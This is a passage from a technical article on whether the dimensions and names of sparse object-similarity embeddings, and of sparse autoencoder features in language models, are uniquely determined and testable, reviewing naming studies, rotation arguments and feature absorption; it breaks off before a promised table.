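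The existing judgments may be enough for a first attempt. The 12,340 participants made about 381 judgments each on average, which is few for estimating 66 personal weights. Weights for larger groups would be easier to estimate. Contier and colleagues report that 6,619 of the participants were women and 4,400 were men. If both groups made the average number of judgments per person, the women made about 2.5 million and the men about 1.7 million, each more than Zheng and colleagues had for their whole embedding. A shared table could be fitted with separate weights for the two groups. This would determine the axes only if the groups weight the dimensions in different proportions. If the differences are small, the axes will be imprecise.

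Two preprints come close to this test. *Modeling individual mental representations underlying similarity judgments* uses the odd-one-out task to find a set of features that people share, while allowing for differences between individuals. *Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations* studies such differences in 779 participants who made odd-one-out choices about everyday objects. It is unclear whether anyone has compared the axes of a model that allows for individual differences with those of SPoSE or VICE.

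If INDSCAL returned clearly different axes from SPoSE, the SPoSE axes would not be the properties that people weight differently. But if everyone weighted the dimensions in nearly the same proportions, the test would be inconclusive and would not count against the SPoSE axes.

A unique answer can also be wrong, because INDSCAL assumes that people differ only in how much they stretch the shared axes. If some people combine colour and shape in a way others don't, the model will still return one set of axes. We can check the assumption by replacing $D_p$ with a matrix that may have nonzero entries off the diagonal. If that predicts held-out choices much better, people don't simply stretch the same axes. Heiser traces the case for the assumption to Cattell's 1944 principle that a genuine factor should grow or shrink as a whole when circumstances change. This is plausible for something like colour,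 which a person can care about more or less, but less obvious for a column such as "bug-related/non-mammalian/disgusting".

### Judging by one dimension at a time

Experimenters can also try to make people use a single dimension. The psychologist Wendell Garner distinguished *separable* dimensions, where people can attend to one and ignore the other, from *integral* dimensions, where they can't. In experiments that he and Gary Felfoldy published in 1970, people sorted cards into two piles by one dimension as fast as they could. The other dimension either stayed constant, varied independently or varied in step with the first. When the dimensions were the lightness and saturation of a colour, independent variation slowed people down and variation in step sped them up. When the dimensions were the size of a circle and the angle of a line through it, neither kind of variation made much difference.

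To test an embedding, an experimenter could choose objects that are high or low on "metallic" and on "round", and use feedback to teach people to sort them by one of these dimensions. Teaching by feedback avoids using a label, which might tell people what to attend to. Other participants would learn to sort by the same axes turned 45 degrees, so that one pile held mostly metal things that aren't round and the other mostly round things that aren't metal. If people use the fitted axes and these are separable, variation irrelevant to the rule should interfere less with sorting by the original axes than by the turned ones.

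Equal interference would mean that people have no preferred axes for these two properties, even if it takes two numbers to describe how objects differ in them. Less interference for the turned rule would be direct evidence against the fitted columns. The experiment would be hard to control because no set of everyday objects can hold the other 64 dimensions constant. It is unclear whether anyone has tried it on a sparse similarity embedding.

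Differences on separable dimensions also tend to add up, whereas differences on integral dimensions tend to combine as straight-line distance. If two objects differ by 1 on each of two dimensions, the differences add up to 2. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the objects differ on only one axis, and the total is 1.41. Unlike SPoSE's dot products, summed differences depend on the choice of axes, so a model that uses them could favour one set of axes even with pooled judgments.

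An easier experiment keeps the odd-one-out task and changes the instructions. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking people to group objects by a specific attribute, such as size or colour, to complement the SPoSE dimensions. These different instructions could also take the place of the different people in INDSCAL. Someone told to judge by colour should give much more weight to a few colour dimensions and much less to the rest, so the weights would differ far more between instructions than we can expect between ordinary participants.

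If an instruction to judge by colour slightly changed the weights of dozens of columns, or if the model needed off-diagonal entries to fit the choices, colour would not lie along the fitted axes. Even if the test showed that colour did lie along them, people might not treat it as a separate dimension without the instruction.

### Typicality within a category

Some studies look at one column at a time, for example by comparing its weights with typicality ratings. A sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin, and some foods are likewise more typical than others. The test is whether foods with more weight on "food-related" are also rated as more typical. Hebart and colleagues ran this kind of test on the 2020 embedding, and Contier and colleagues list typicality among the behaviours that the dimensions capture.

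A column's correlation with typicality depends on the choice of axes, but not by much. If the correlation is 0.6, turning the column 20 degrees towards another that has equal variance and is uncorrelated with both the first column and typicality lowers it to 0.56. With 50 foods, we couldn't reliably detect the difference. Turning the column towards one that is related to typicality could raise the correlation.

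The result may also follow from the similarities alone. People tend to find an object more typical of its category the more it resembles the other members. An apple's average similarity to other foods is the dot product of its weights with the average weights of those foods, and rotating the table doesn't change it. If foods load mostly on one column, a food's average similarity to the others is roughly proportional to its weight on that column. The column would then correlate with typicality even if people had only compared foods with one another and had no separate dimension for food.

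A better test would check whether the column predicts typicality after controlling for average similarity, and whether it does so better than rotated columns. If it doesn't, the typicality result supports the similarities but not the choice of axes.

### Neurons and network units

Each neuron or artificial network unit defines an axis, because it has its own response to every image. Researchers who compare two brains or networks by their similarity matrices ignore these axes. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that depends on them. It matches the units of two networks as closely as possible, regardless of order, and the match gets worse if one network's units are replaced by rotated mixtures. They found that the axes of networks with different architectures and training images agreed better than chance.

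Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended this to brains in a conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images or sounds. They also report that these axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring. Recordings often contain noisy or inactive units, which complicate such comparisons because a full matching has to pair them with something. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) introduces a version that can leave units unmatched.

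The agreement probably arises because networks process each unit separately. Many set negative activations to zero, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same activations become (0, −1.41), and setting the negative value to zero gives (0, 0), so the next layer receives different information. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether such constraints make some axes better for performance by training networks to align with a reference network's axes or to avoid them.

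Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that if the activations of two networks are linear functions of each other in two successive layers, then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity affects the task has a counterpart in the other network, up to a change of scale. For example, if a task needs at least 40 such units in a layer of 50, at least 80% of the layer's units must have counterparts. The exact theorem requires perfect linear agreement, which real networks and brains don't reach, but the paper also has approximate versions.

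None of this shows that brains or networks use the columns of a similarity embedding. SPoSE has no step that treats each dimension separately in the way the theorem requires. The brain could have privileged axes that we can learn nothing about from the judgments.

Contier and colleagues come closest to testing the link. They measured how concentrated each voxel's 66 regression weights were, from 0 if all dimensions have the same weight to 1 if a single dimension has all of it. Unlike predictive accuracy, this measure depends on the axes. In two dimensions, a voxel with weights of (1, 0) scores 1, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, its weights become (0.71, 0.71) and it scores 0. Weights were more concentrated in regions that respond to faces and bodies than in other parts of the visual system.

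Voxel tuning would be evidence for these axes if it were sparser on them than on rotated axes. Contier and colleagues instead compared voxels with one another and with voxels that the model predicted poorly. Even the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces, was tuned to several related dimensions, including "head-related", "body-part-related" and "animal-related". Rotated axes might describe its response with fewer dimensions.

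A random rotation of all 66 columns would bring nearly any voxel's score to about 0.5, if negative weights count as zero, so the fitted axes could easily score higher while still being far from the true ones. Rotations that keep the table non-negative, or that turn pairs of columns by moderate angles, would give a more informative comparison. If the fitted axes gave no sparser tuning than these rotations, the brain data would provide no reason to prefer them. The fitted axes could still be right, because a voxel averages over many neurons, and people may judge similarity by properties that no region of visual cortex represents separately.

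Recordings from neurons would partly avoid the averaging. Mahner and colleagues fitted SRF to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects, made while the animals saw images of all 1,854 THINGS objects. They first turned the recordings into similarities that depend only on distances, which discards the axes of the recording channels. We could therefore check whether SRF's columns line up with individual channels better than rotated columns do. Better alignment would be independent evidence that sparse non-negative axes are also axes of the brain, at least in macaques. Without it, SRF could still describe the similarities well, but researchers would have no grounds for reading its columns as the tuning of neurons.

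## How people name the dimensions and how names can be tested

The names given to the fitted columns can be wrong even if the columns lie along the axes people use. To name a dimension, researchers usually show a small group of volunteers objects from different points along it and ask them to write down what it seems to measure.

### The naming studies

Both participants and researchers named the dimensions that Hebart and colleagues published in 2020, and later studies have followed the same general plan. In *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025), Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues fitted SPoSE to judgments of 600 close-up photographs of materials such as brass, fleece and oil, and obtained 36 dimensions. For each dimension, 20 native English speakers saw images ordered from high to low weight and typed in about two labels each on average, or 40 in total. The most frequent label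 became the published name.

Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025), in *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, did the same with 768 one-second videos of people doing things like slicing, saluting or riding a bicycle. They obtained 28 dimensions and had 21 participants label them, a number taken from the 2020 study. For each dimension, participants saw up to 21 videos arranged in seven steps from very typical to not typical at all, and could play any of them. The researchers told them to consider the whole scale, not only its high end. Participants wrote their labels in German, and the researchers translated these with DeepL and asked ChatGPT-4 for one label that best summarized each list. For the examples in their main figure, the researchers chose names by looking at the top videos. A dimension can therefore have names from the participants, ChatGPT-4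 and the researchers.

Almeida, Fracasso and colleagues (2023), in *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, asked 60 people to sort 80 handheld objects into piles by function, by how one handles them and by appearance. Multidimensional scaling, which places objects so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities, gave 15 dimensions. Each has two meaningful ends, such as "Kitchen vs. Office", and is neither sparse nor non-negative. Another 43 people saw the ten most extreme objects at each end, as words or as pictures, and offered up to five labels for the difference between the two ends. They knew whether the dimension came from the sorting by function, handling or appearance, which ruled out many possible answers.

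Mahner and colleagues collected names for 70 dimensions of an image-recognition network, VGG-16. For each dimension, twelve people viewed a grid of 30 images and wrote up to five labels, though computer crashes left three participants' data incomplete.

| Study | Dimensions | Labellers | What they saw | Source of the displayed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, 2025 | 36 | 20 | images from high to low weight | most frequent label |
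| Actions, 2025 | 28 | 21 | up to 21 videos in seven steps | researchers in the main figure, ChatGPT-4 in the full list |
| Handheld objects, 2023 | 15 | 43 | ten objects from each end | most frequent label after the researchers had grouped similar ones |
| Image network, 2025 | 70 | 12 | top images and images down to the 32nd percentile | the six most frequent labels, as a word cloud |

### How far the labellers agree

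People interpreted most of the handheld-object dimensions similarly, but for some dimensions the top label had a share of only about 20%. Agreement was lowest on the later dimensions, which explain less of the sorting.

Schmidt and colleagues report much higher agreement. The three most frequent labels for a material dimension made up 81% of answers on average, which would be about 32 of 40. The reported range across dimensions is 15% to 85%. If one dimension is at 15%, the other 35 must average 83%, just below the maximum. It would be surprising if 35 dimensions came out so evenly, so one of the reported numbers may be a mistake.

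Even if the 81% is correct, it doesn't measure how far people agreed on the meaning. If the three most frequent labels for one dimension were "stone", "rock" and "mineral", people would have described much the same property in different words. If the labels were "hot", "red" and "lava", they would have named a temperature, a colour and a substance. We would expect different values for red wool and boiling water depending on which of these labels was right, but the total would be the same. This confusion is realistic, because the dimensions named "hot" and "red" cluster together in this embedding.

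Agreement also depends on how researchers group differently worded answers. Suppose 20 people each give one label, and six say "kitchen", five "cooking", four "food preparation", and the rest something else. Agreement is 30% if we count exact words and 75% if we treat the first three labels as the same. Grouping them is reasonable, but it hides a difference that matters for some objects, such as a dish sponge, which belongs in the kitchen but isn't used for cooking.

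Word clouds can make people seem to agree more than they did. In their main figure, Schmidt and colleagues left out every label that only one person had mentioned, although their supplement shows the full clouds. If 40 labels included three words mentioned ten, six and four times, and 20 words mentioned once each, the shortened cloud would show only three words and hide half the answers. ChatGPT-4's summaries of the action labels can hide even more disagreement, because they reduce any list to a single name, however much its entries conflict. The prompt gave the model only the words, so it couldn't check them against the videos.

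Sometimes the dimension itself mixes several properties. Two names in the materials study are "golden, shiny" and "lines, long, vertical, tubular". These lists don't show whether each image with a high weight has all of the properties or whether different images have different ones. Labellers who disagree about a mixed dimension may all be right, because each has noticed a different part of what it measures.

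Schmidt and colleagues warn that words are unlikely to capture every nuance of a dimension, and that the most frequent label is not a perfect summary. They expect problems only if later researchers rely on the names without looking at the weights. This is easy to do once a name is in use. For example, Mahner and colleagues borrowed the names for their human dimensions from people who had looked at a different embedding.

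### Two labels for the same top ten

Suppose that people name a column after seeing only its ten highest objects, which include a trumpet, a tap and a new coin. All ten are made of metal and all ten are shiny. "Metallic" and "shiny" then fit equally well, and the labellers may well all choose "metallic". To find out which label describes the column, we have to look further down. The weights below are invented:

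| Object | Weight | Metal? | Shiny? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten highest objects | 1.6 to 2.4 | yes | yes |
| glass vase | 1.0 | no | yes |
| patent-leather shoe | 0.9 | no | yes |
| pearl | 0.8 | no | yes |
| rusty anchor | 0.2 | yes | no |
| cast-iron pan | 0.1 | yes | no |
| old horseshoe | 0 | yes | no |
| pillow, carrot, brick, log | 0 | no | no |

The labels "shiny" and "metallic" each apply to 13 of the 20 objects. If the ten highest weights average 2.0 and are evenly spread, "shiny" correlates with the weights at 0.89 and "metallic" at 0.61. The column therefore measures shininess, even if every labeller wrote "metallic". Agreement between labellers doesn't rule out this mistake, because they all saw the same ten objects.

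Showing people the whole range of a dimension, as Schmidt and colleagues and Bockes and colleagues did, makes them less likely to choose the wrong label but doesn't rule it out. In the actions study, each step of the scale had at most three videos. If none of the videos fits one label but not the other, people still have no reason to prefer the right one. The people who labelled VGG-16's dimensions saw images only from the upper third of each ranking.

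### Why noise can have a name

Mahner, Lam and colleagues warn that in SRF, surplus dimensions fitted to noise can look coherent. The same warning applies to naming studies, because someone who has to supply a label will look for something most of the objects share and will often find it.

A rough calculation shows how easily a person can find a name for a random group of objects. Suppose there are 100 unrelated properties, such as "found outdoors" or "longer than it is wide", and each applies to 30% of objects. For ten objects drawn at random, the chance that a given property applies to at least seven of them is about 1%. The chance that at least one of the 100 properties applies to at least seven is about 66%. A person willing to overlook three exceptions could therefore name about two-thirds of random groups.

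The top objects of a noise column may be even easier to name than a random group. For instance, if the noise comes from a few unusual judgments about kitchen objects, several of those objects can end up near the top. Researchers could measure how often people name noise by mixing a few noise columns into the naming task and allowing "no common property" as an answer. The experts who rated the dimensions for Mahner and colleagues could call a dimension not interpretable.

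### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Researchers who analyse text faced the same problem earlier. A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, and each topic is a ranked list of words without a name. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested such lists by *word intrusion*. People saw a topic's top five words mixed with an intruder, a word that ranked low in that topic but high in another, and had to pick it out. In a list such as "violin, flute, kidney, trumpet, cello, harp", the intruder is obvious. In an incoherent topic, people have to guess and are right one time in six. Topic models that predicted new text better sometimes had less coherent topics.

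Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) used the word intrusion test on a sparse, non-negative embedding of words, a forerunner of SPoSE. People found the intruders much more often in its columns than in columns from singular value decomposition, a standard method that allows negative values and has no sparsity penalty. The test's results depend on the choice of axes, unlike predictions from all columns together, so researchers could also use it to compare the columns of an object embedding with rotated versions of them.

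Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) later automated the test, replacing the human judges with data on how often words occur together. Hoyle and colleagues (2021) then found that automatic coherence scores could rank one topic model above another when human judges saw no clear difference. For features inside neural networks, language models now often both write the labels and check them.

An intrusion test checks whether the objects ranked highest on a dimension belong together, not whether the dimension's name is right. If five shiny metal objects appear with a pillow, people will pick out the pillow whether they are thinking of metal or of shininess.

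### Rating objects without a label

In 2020, Hebart and colleagues introduced a test that covers more of the range. People saw an unlabelled scale for each dimension, illustrated with example objects, and marked where a new object belonged on it. The researchers then calculated how similar the objects were, using these ratings instead of the model's weights. The resulting similarities were close to the model's own, which showed that people could understand the scales from the examples alone.

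Bockes and colleagues repeated this with actions. The 21 people who had just named the 28 dimensions placed 20 randomly chosen videos on each dimension. The researchers averaged the placements across people to give each video a profile of 28 ratings, then measured the similarity of every pair of videos by correlating their profiles. They calculated similarities from the model's weights in the same way. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.83).

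This is evidence that people can understand the scales, but it doesn't test the names, because no name appears in the task. If a scale runs from a trumpet to a pillow, with a glass vase in the middle, a person can place a pearl next to the vase without deciding whether the scale is about metal or shininess. The participants had also just invented their own labels, so different people may have had different properties in mind when rating the same scale.

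Bockes and colleagues also wanted to know whether people use these dimensions to judge similarity. We can't determine this from the ratings, because a participant could do well by finding the example that looks most like the new video and clicking beside it, which requires only a sense of overall similarity, not of separate dimensions. People could probably do this on rotated scales too, and comparing whole profiles would then have given a similar result.

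Comparing whole profiles can also hide individual dimensions that people failed to understand. The same data could be used to correlate ratings with weights separately for each dimension, but 20 videos are few for this because the dimensions are sparse. If 5% of all videos have a high weight on a dimension, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 does, and we would then learn almost nothing from people's ratings about the upper part of the scale.

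### Learning a dimension from examples

Almeida and colleagues tested their dimensions by teaching each participant one dimension without giving its label. The screen showed the names of the two most extreme objects, such as a pepper grinder and a horn, and the participant had to decide which was closer to a third object. At first, participants only read the correct answers for 20 objects, mostly from near the two ends. They then practised on 50 objects from the whole range, with feedback after every answer. Finally, they judged all 80 objects without feedback, including 30 they hadn't seen in training.

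People who had learned a dimension should have chosen its upper end more often for objects that scored higher on it, including objects they had not been trained on. Almeida and colleagues divided the dimension's range into ten bins, fitted an S-shaped curve to each participant's choices, and measured how closely the choices followed it. The fit was good for most dimensions but tended to be worse for the later ones.

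They also ran two controls. One used the scores of a real dimension after shuffling them among the objects, and the other ranked the objects by how common their names are. People did not generalize in either case. Ten people learned each of the 15 dimensions and 30 learned each control, for a total of 210. (The paper also gives a figure of 270, but only 210 agrees with its total of 339 participants.)

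Unlike most naming studies, the experiment tests people on objects they weren't trained on, drawn from the whole range, and includes a control with shuffled scores. But shuffling makes the control too hard for a fair comparison. On a real dimension, similar objects tend to have similar scores, so people can answer "pepper grinder" for a salt shaker because they have learned that answer for a similar object. Shuffling removes this help. A control that used a rotated dimension would keep it, and would show whether people learn the original axes more easily than others. This matters especially here because multidimensional scaling fits only distances and so doesn't determine the axes.

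This test did not use the names either. A person could sort objects well between the pepper grinder and the horn without thinking of "Cooking vs. Sports", the published name of that dimension.

### A case where the names looked right

Mahner and colleagues ran more tests on their dimension names than the other naming studies did. They had VGG-16 do the odd-one-out task on triplets from a set of 24,102 photographs. For each triplet, they compared the activations in the layer just before the network's output, treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar, and recorded the third image as the odd one out. They fitted VICE to 20 million of these choices, which gave 70 dimensions for the network. They also fitted it to the human judgments for comparison.

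Two experts from their laboratory then rated the dimensions without knowing which came from people and which from networks. They decided whether each dimension was visual, semantic (about what an object is or what people know about it), a mixture of both, or unclear. They also judged whether it reflected one concept, several, or no recognizable concept. They agreed on 81.86% of the answers to the first question and 90% of those to the second, and a third rater settled the rest. Human dimensions were mostly semantic, while network dimensions were more often visual or mixed. The network dimensions were also less interpretable overall. Four other networks also had more visual and mixed dimensions than people did.

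These counts depend on the choice of axes, because a rotation can turn a semantic column and a visual column into two mixed ones. Mahner and colleagues used the same fitting method for people and networks, so the method alone can't explain the difference between them, but a different prior could change the exact proportions.

Many of the network's dimensions had convincing names, such as "food-related" and "round". To test the names, Mahner and colleagues needed each dimension's value for images outside the original set, so they trained a ridge regression to predict the dimensions from the network's activations. The regression explained over 75% of the variance in every dimension and over 85% in most. They then tested the names in three ways.

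The first test used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, in this case the value of a dimension. The highlighted parts fitted the names given to the dimensions.

Next, they generated images to score as high as possible on a chosen dimension. They created 100,000 random images with the image generator StyleGAN-XL, kept the highest-scoring ones, and changed them step by step to raise their scores further. The procedure also rewarded images that scored high on that dimension but not on others. The resulting images again seemed to match the labels people had given.

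Finally, they changed the colour, shape or background of images and checked whether the dimensions responded as expected from their names. The dimensions mostly did. This tests the names more directly than the other two tests because it separates properties that usually occur together in photographs. For example, a dimension named "green" is misnamed if its value stays the same when a green leaf is recoloured blue.

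After earlier tests seemed to support the names, Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions with the human ones. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 overall, and the best-matching pairs of dimensions reached 0.80. For some well-matched pairs, they looked for images with a high weight on one dimension and a low weight on the other. Some animals had high weights on the human version of the animal dimension but very low weights on the network's version, which also gave high weights to cages, mesh and natural objects. The network's version of a dimension named for string included objects that weren't string-like, and Mahner and colleagues suggest that it may respond to thin, curvy things.

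The earlier tests could miss this. Suppose the network's animal dimension really measures a fine, repeated texture, such as fur, scales or wire mesh. In a photograph of a cat, the heat map would highlight the cat. Images generated to maximize the dimension might well show furry animals, and removing the animal from an image would lower the value. All three results would fit the name "animal-related". Only an image of a smooth-skinned animal or an empty wire cage would reveal the mistake, and someone who starts with the highest-scoring images may never look at one.

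The comparison with people also has a weakness. A search for the largest disagreements is bound to find some, because even a correlation of 0.80 between two dimensions leaves 36% of the variance in each unexplained by the other. Mahner and colleagues could check how much of this is noise by fitting two human embeddings to separate halves of the judgments and searching for disagreements between them in the same way. If cages and mesh don't appear there, they are a property of the network's dimension rather than noise. We think they probably are, because the misplaced images look alike in some way, and fitting errors would be less likely to favour one kind of object.

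To find which dimensions matter most for individual choices, Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time for each of 10 million triplets and recorded which removal changed the predicted choice the most. The most important dimension was usually semantic for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for the network. People and the network often chose the same object for different reasons. Two dimensions can therefore lead to the same choices in most triplets and still need different names.

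### A test of the name itself

To test a name, researchers should fix its wording before they collect any ratings. "Metallic", for example, could mean made of metal or looking like metal, and a silver-coloured plastic toy is metallic only in the second sense. Raters who have never seen the column would then score the stated property in objects that the labellers had not seen. If the name is right, their average scores should match the objects' weights.

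The objects have to cover the whole range of weights, but a random sample would contain too many zeros. In an average column of the 2019 embedding, about 170 of 240 randomly chosen objects would have a weight of zero. A name could do well on this sample just by not applying to most objects. It would be better to draw about half the sample from objects with weights above zero, and to report both how well the ratings separate these objects from the zeros and how well they predict the order of the weights above zero.

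Raters should also score the same objects on rival labels, because a column that correlates at 0.6 with ratings of "metallic" may correlate at 0.7 with ratings of "shiny". If the two sets of ratings correlate with each other at 0.7, an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires roughly 240 objects. For a name like "bug-related/non-mammalian/disgusting", raters should score each part separately. A regression can then show whether all three parts are needed to predict the column or one is enough.

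Some of the control columns should be versions of the fitted columns, rotated far enough to change how they rank the objects. New labellers should name these, because reusing the original names would give the original columns an unfair advantage. If the new names predict the rotated weights as well as the old names predict the original ones, a good name is not evidence for the fitted axes. Other controls could be columns with shuffled weights, or columns that appeared in a fit to one half of the judgments but not the other. These would show how well names can predict weights when a column has little or no meaning to name.

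Researchers have carried out parts of this test. Zheng and colleagues predicted a wide range of weights from listed properties, but they identified the most influential properties after the fit, so the result doesn't test a name fixed in advance. Hebart and colleagues and Bockes and colleagues collected ratings of individual objects or actions, and Almeida and colleagues used objects not used in training and shuffled scores, but none of these tests used names. Mahner and colleagues used blind raters and changed images to test predictions from the names, but the raters classified the dimensions rather than scoring individual objects. It is unclear whether anyone has done the complete test, with fixed names, rival labels and rotated columns, on a sparse similarity embedding.

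Testing the names this way would be feasible. With 240 objects, three candidate labels and ten raters, one dimension takes 7,200 ratings, and all 66 take about 475,000. That is about a tenth of the number of judgments in the 2023 data set. Adding a control column with the same number of ratings for every dimension would raise it to about a fifth. A researcher who relies on only a few dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "food-related", could test those names first.

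## The same problems in features found inside neural networks

Researchers who study language models also fit sparse, non-negative codes to data and then name the columns. They use sparse autoencoders, which they can refit dozens of times and test by changing the language model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer represents every token by a list of numbers called activations. In Pythia-160M, a small open model that appears in many of these studies, the list has 768 numbers. A single number is often high for several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few features that are meant to be easier to interpret.

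For a token with activations $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(Ax + a), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It gives every feature $f$ a strength $z_f$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero and leaves the rest positive. The list $z$ is the token's *code*. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts $A$, $a$, $D$ and $b$ to minimize

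$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} \Big( \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_f z_f \Big),$$

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty like SPoSE's. The popular TopK version has no such penalty. It keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token, for example 64, and sets the others to zero.

The codes form a table with one row per token and one column per feature, much like an embedding. But the autoencoder is fitted to the activations, not to similarities between tokens. Its directions can also lie at any angle to one another, whereas the dot product in an embedding treats the dimensions as if they were at right angles. There are also far more features than activations per token. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) fitted 32,768 features to the 768 activations per token in Pythia-160M.

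### Which uniqueness arguments carry over

When there are more features than activations, knowing the features' directions isn't enough to determine the codes. For example, two activations might be represented by three features with directions (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The activations (1, 1) are then the sum of the first and third features, or 1.41 times the second. Both reconstructions are exact, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. It favors the second feature alone, with a penalty of 1.41 compared with 2 for the other two together.

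For embeddings, we showed that any other table with the same similarities is a rotation of the original. That proof requires the data to have as many independent directions as the table has columns, which they don't here. We instead use the theory of sparse dictionary learning, which covers when data determine both the directions and the codes.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every code has at most $k$ non-zero entries and that two different codes of this kind never produce the same activations (the spark condition). They prove that enough varied examples then determine the directions and the codes, apart from the order and scale of the features. The proof doesn't require non-negative codes, because mixing the features would make some codes less sparse.

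One of their corollaries applies to rotations. If $k$ is smaller than the number of dimensions, only reordering and rescaling the axes (including sign changes) keeps every $k$-sparse list of weights $k$-sparse. Exact sparsity could therefore also fix the axes of a similarity embedding if the objects covered enough different combinations of dimensions.

For the theorem, Hillar and Sommer draw $k+1$ examples for every possible combination of $k$ features. With 49 dimensions and 14 non-zero weights per object, that would take about ten trillion objects, while THINGS has 1,854. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, it would take a 183-digit number of tokens. This many examples is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say there is room for improvement. Still, the theorem can't be used to certify any dictionary of features that researchers have fitted.

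*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to TopK autoencoders. It proves that the spark condition holds if the encoder recovers every $k$-sparse code from the activations the decoder produces for it. Uniqueness also requires perfect reconstruction, but the GPT-2 autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) explained about 89% of the variance in the activations with 64 active features. The proof shows that unique features are possible in principle, but not that the fitted ones are unique.

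The closest link to similarity embeddings comes from Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, which analyses the version with a penalty. Let the directions $d_f$ have any length, and let $t_f$ be the sum of feature $f$'s strengths over all tokens. Minimizing

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_f \big(\lVert d_f\rVert^2 + t_f^2\big)$$

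gives the same features as before, apart from their scale. Dorrell shows that if we always use the best directions for the given codes, this loss depends on the codes only through their dot products. Any rotation that keeps the codes non-negative therefore leaves the loss unchanged, as in an embedding.

A perfectly trained autoencoder with this penalty will never return nested features with different directions, even if the network uses them. At the best solution, $\lVert d_f\rVert$ equals $t_f$ for every feature, because otherwise we could lower the loss by lengthening the direction and shrinking the strengths, or the reverse. If one feature is active only when another is, we can rotate the pair slightly without changing the loss. But unless the two directions coincide, the rotation makes the lengths and totals unequal, and rescaling the features then lowers the loss, so the nested pair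 was not the best solution. In an embedding, by contrast, nested dimensions fit as well as their rotated versions.

A weaker form of the condition about pure objects applies here. If each feature is active alone for at least one token and inactive for at least half of the tokens, the features pass Dorrell's test for an optimum, whatever the angles between their directions. An optimum must pass this test, but passing it does not guarantee an optimum.

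### General features with missing cases

Suppose that the activations for "poodle" are a direction for dogs, and those for "labrador" are the same direction plus one at right angles to it for what is specific to labradors. In the readable solution, a dog feature is active for both words and a labrador feature is active only for "labrador". "Labrador" then has two strengths of 1 and a penalty of 2. The autoencoder can lower this penalty to 1.41 with a labrador feature whose direction combines the two. At a strength of 1.41, this feature alone reproduces the activations for "labrador" exactly, so the dog feature can stay at zero for that word.

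The dog feature would then be active for every dog except labradors. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*. They trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four known features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the learned general feature was inactive wherever the specific one was active.

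The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One feature was active on most tokens that start with the letter S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed about the same amount.

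To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the word's first letter and set the "short" feature to zero. The model's preference for S fell sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. First letters are an unusual kind of concept, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

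Absorption and the rotation of nested dimensions both remove items from the general column, but the rotation also changes the specific one. In the earlier food and fruit example, the rotation left lemon with no weight on the food column and spread the fruit column over all foods. An embedding can't leave apple out of the food column and keep the fruit column for fruit alone, because apple and bread would then share no dimension and their similarity would be zero. An autoencoder can leave labradors out of the dog feature and keep the labrador feature for labradors alone, because the labrador direction still overlaps with the dog direction.

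A mathematics feature in a small autoencoder may split into algebra and geometry features in a larger one. Dorrell shows that, with enough features, the best solution for the version with a penalty can have a separate feature for every direction in which the data lie. The number of features is therefore not a measure of how many concepts the network uses.

### Refitting the autoencoder

An early report, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), compared two random seeds and called training robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose tested larger TopK autoencoders that saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting values. They paired the features of two runs one to one and measured the cosine similarity of their directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the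 decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

Later studies used other networks and rules. They include *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). All the results in the table are for TopK autoencoders.

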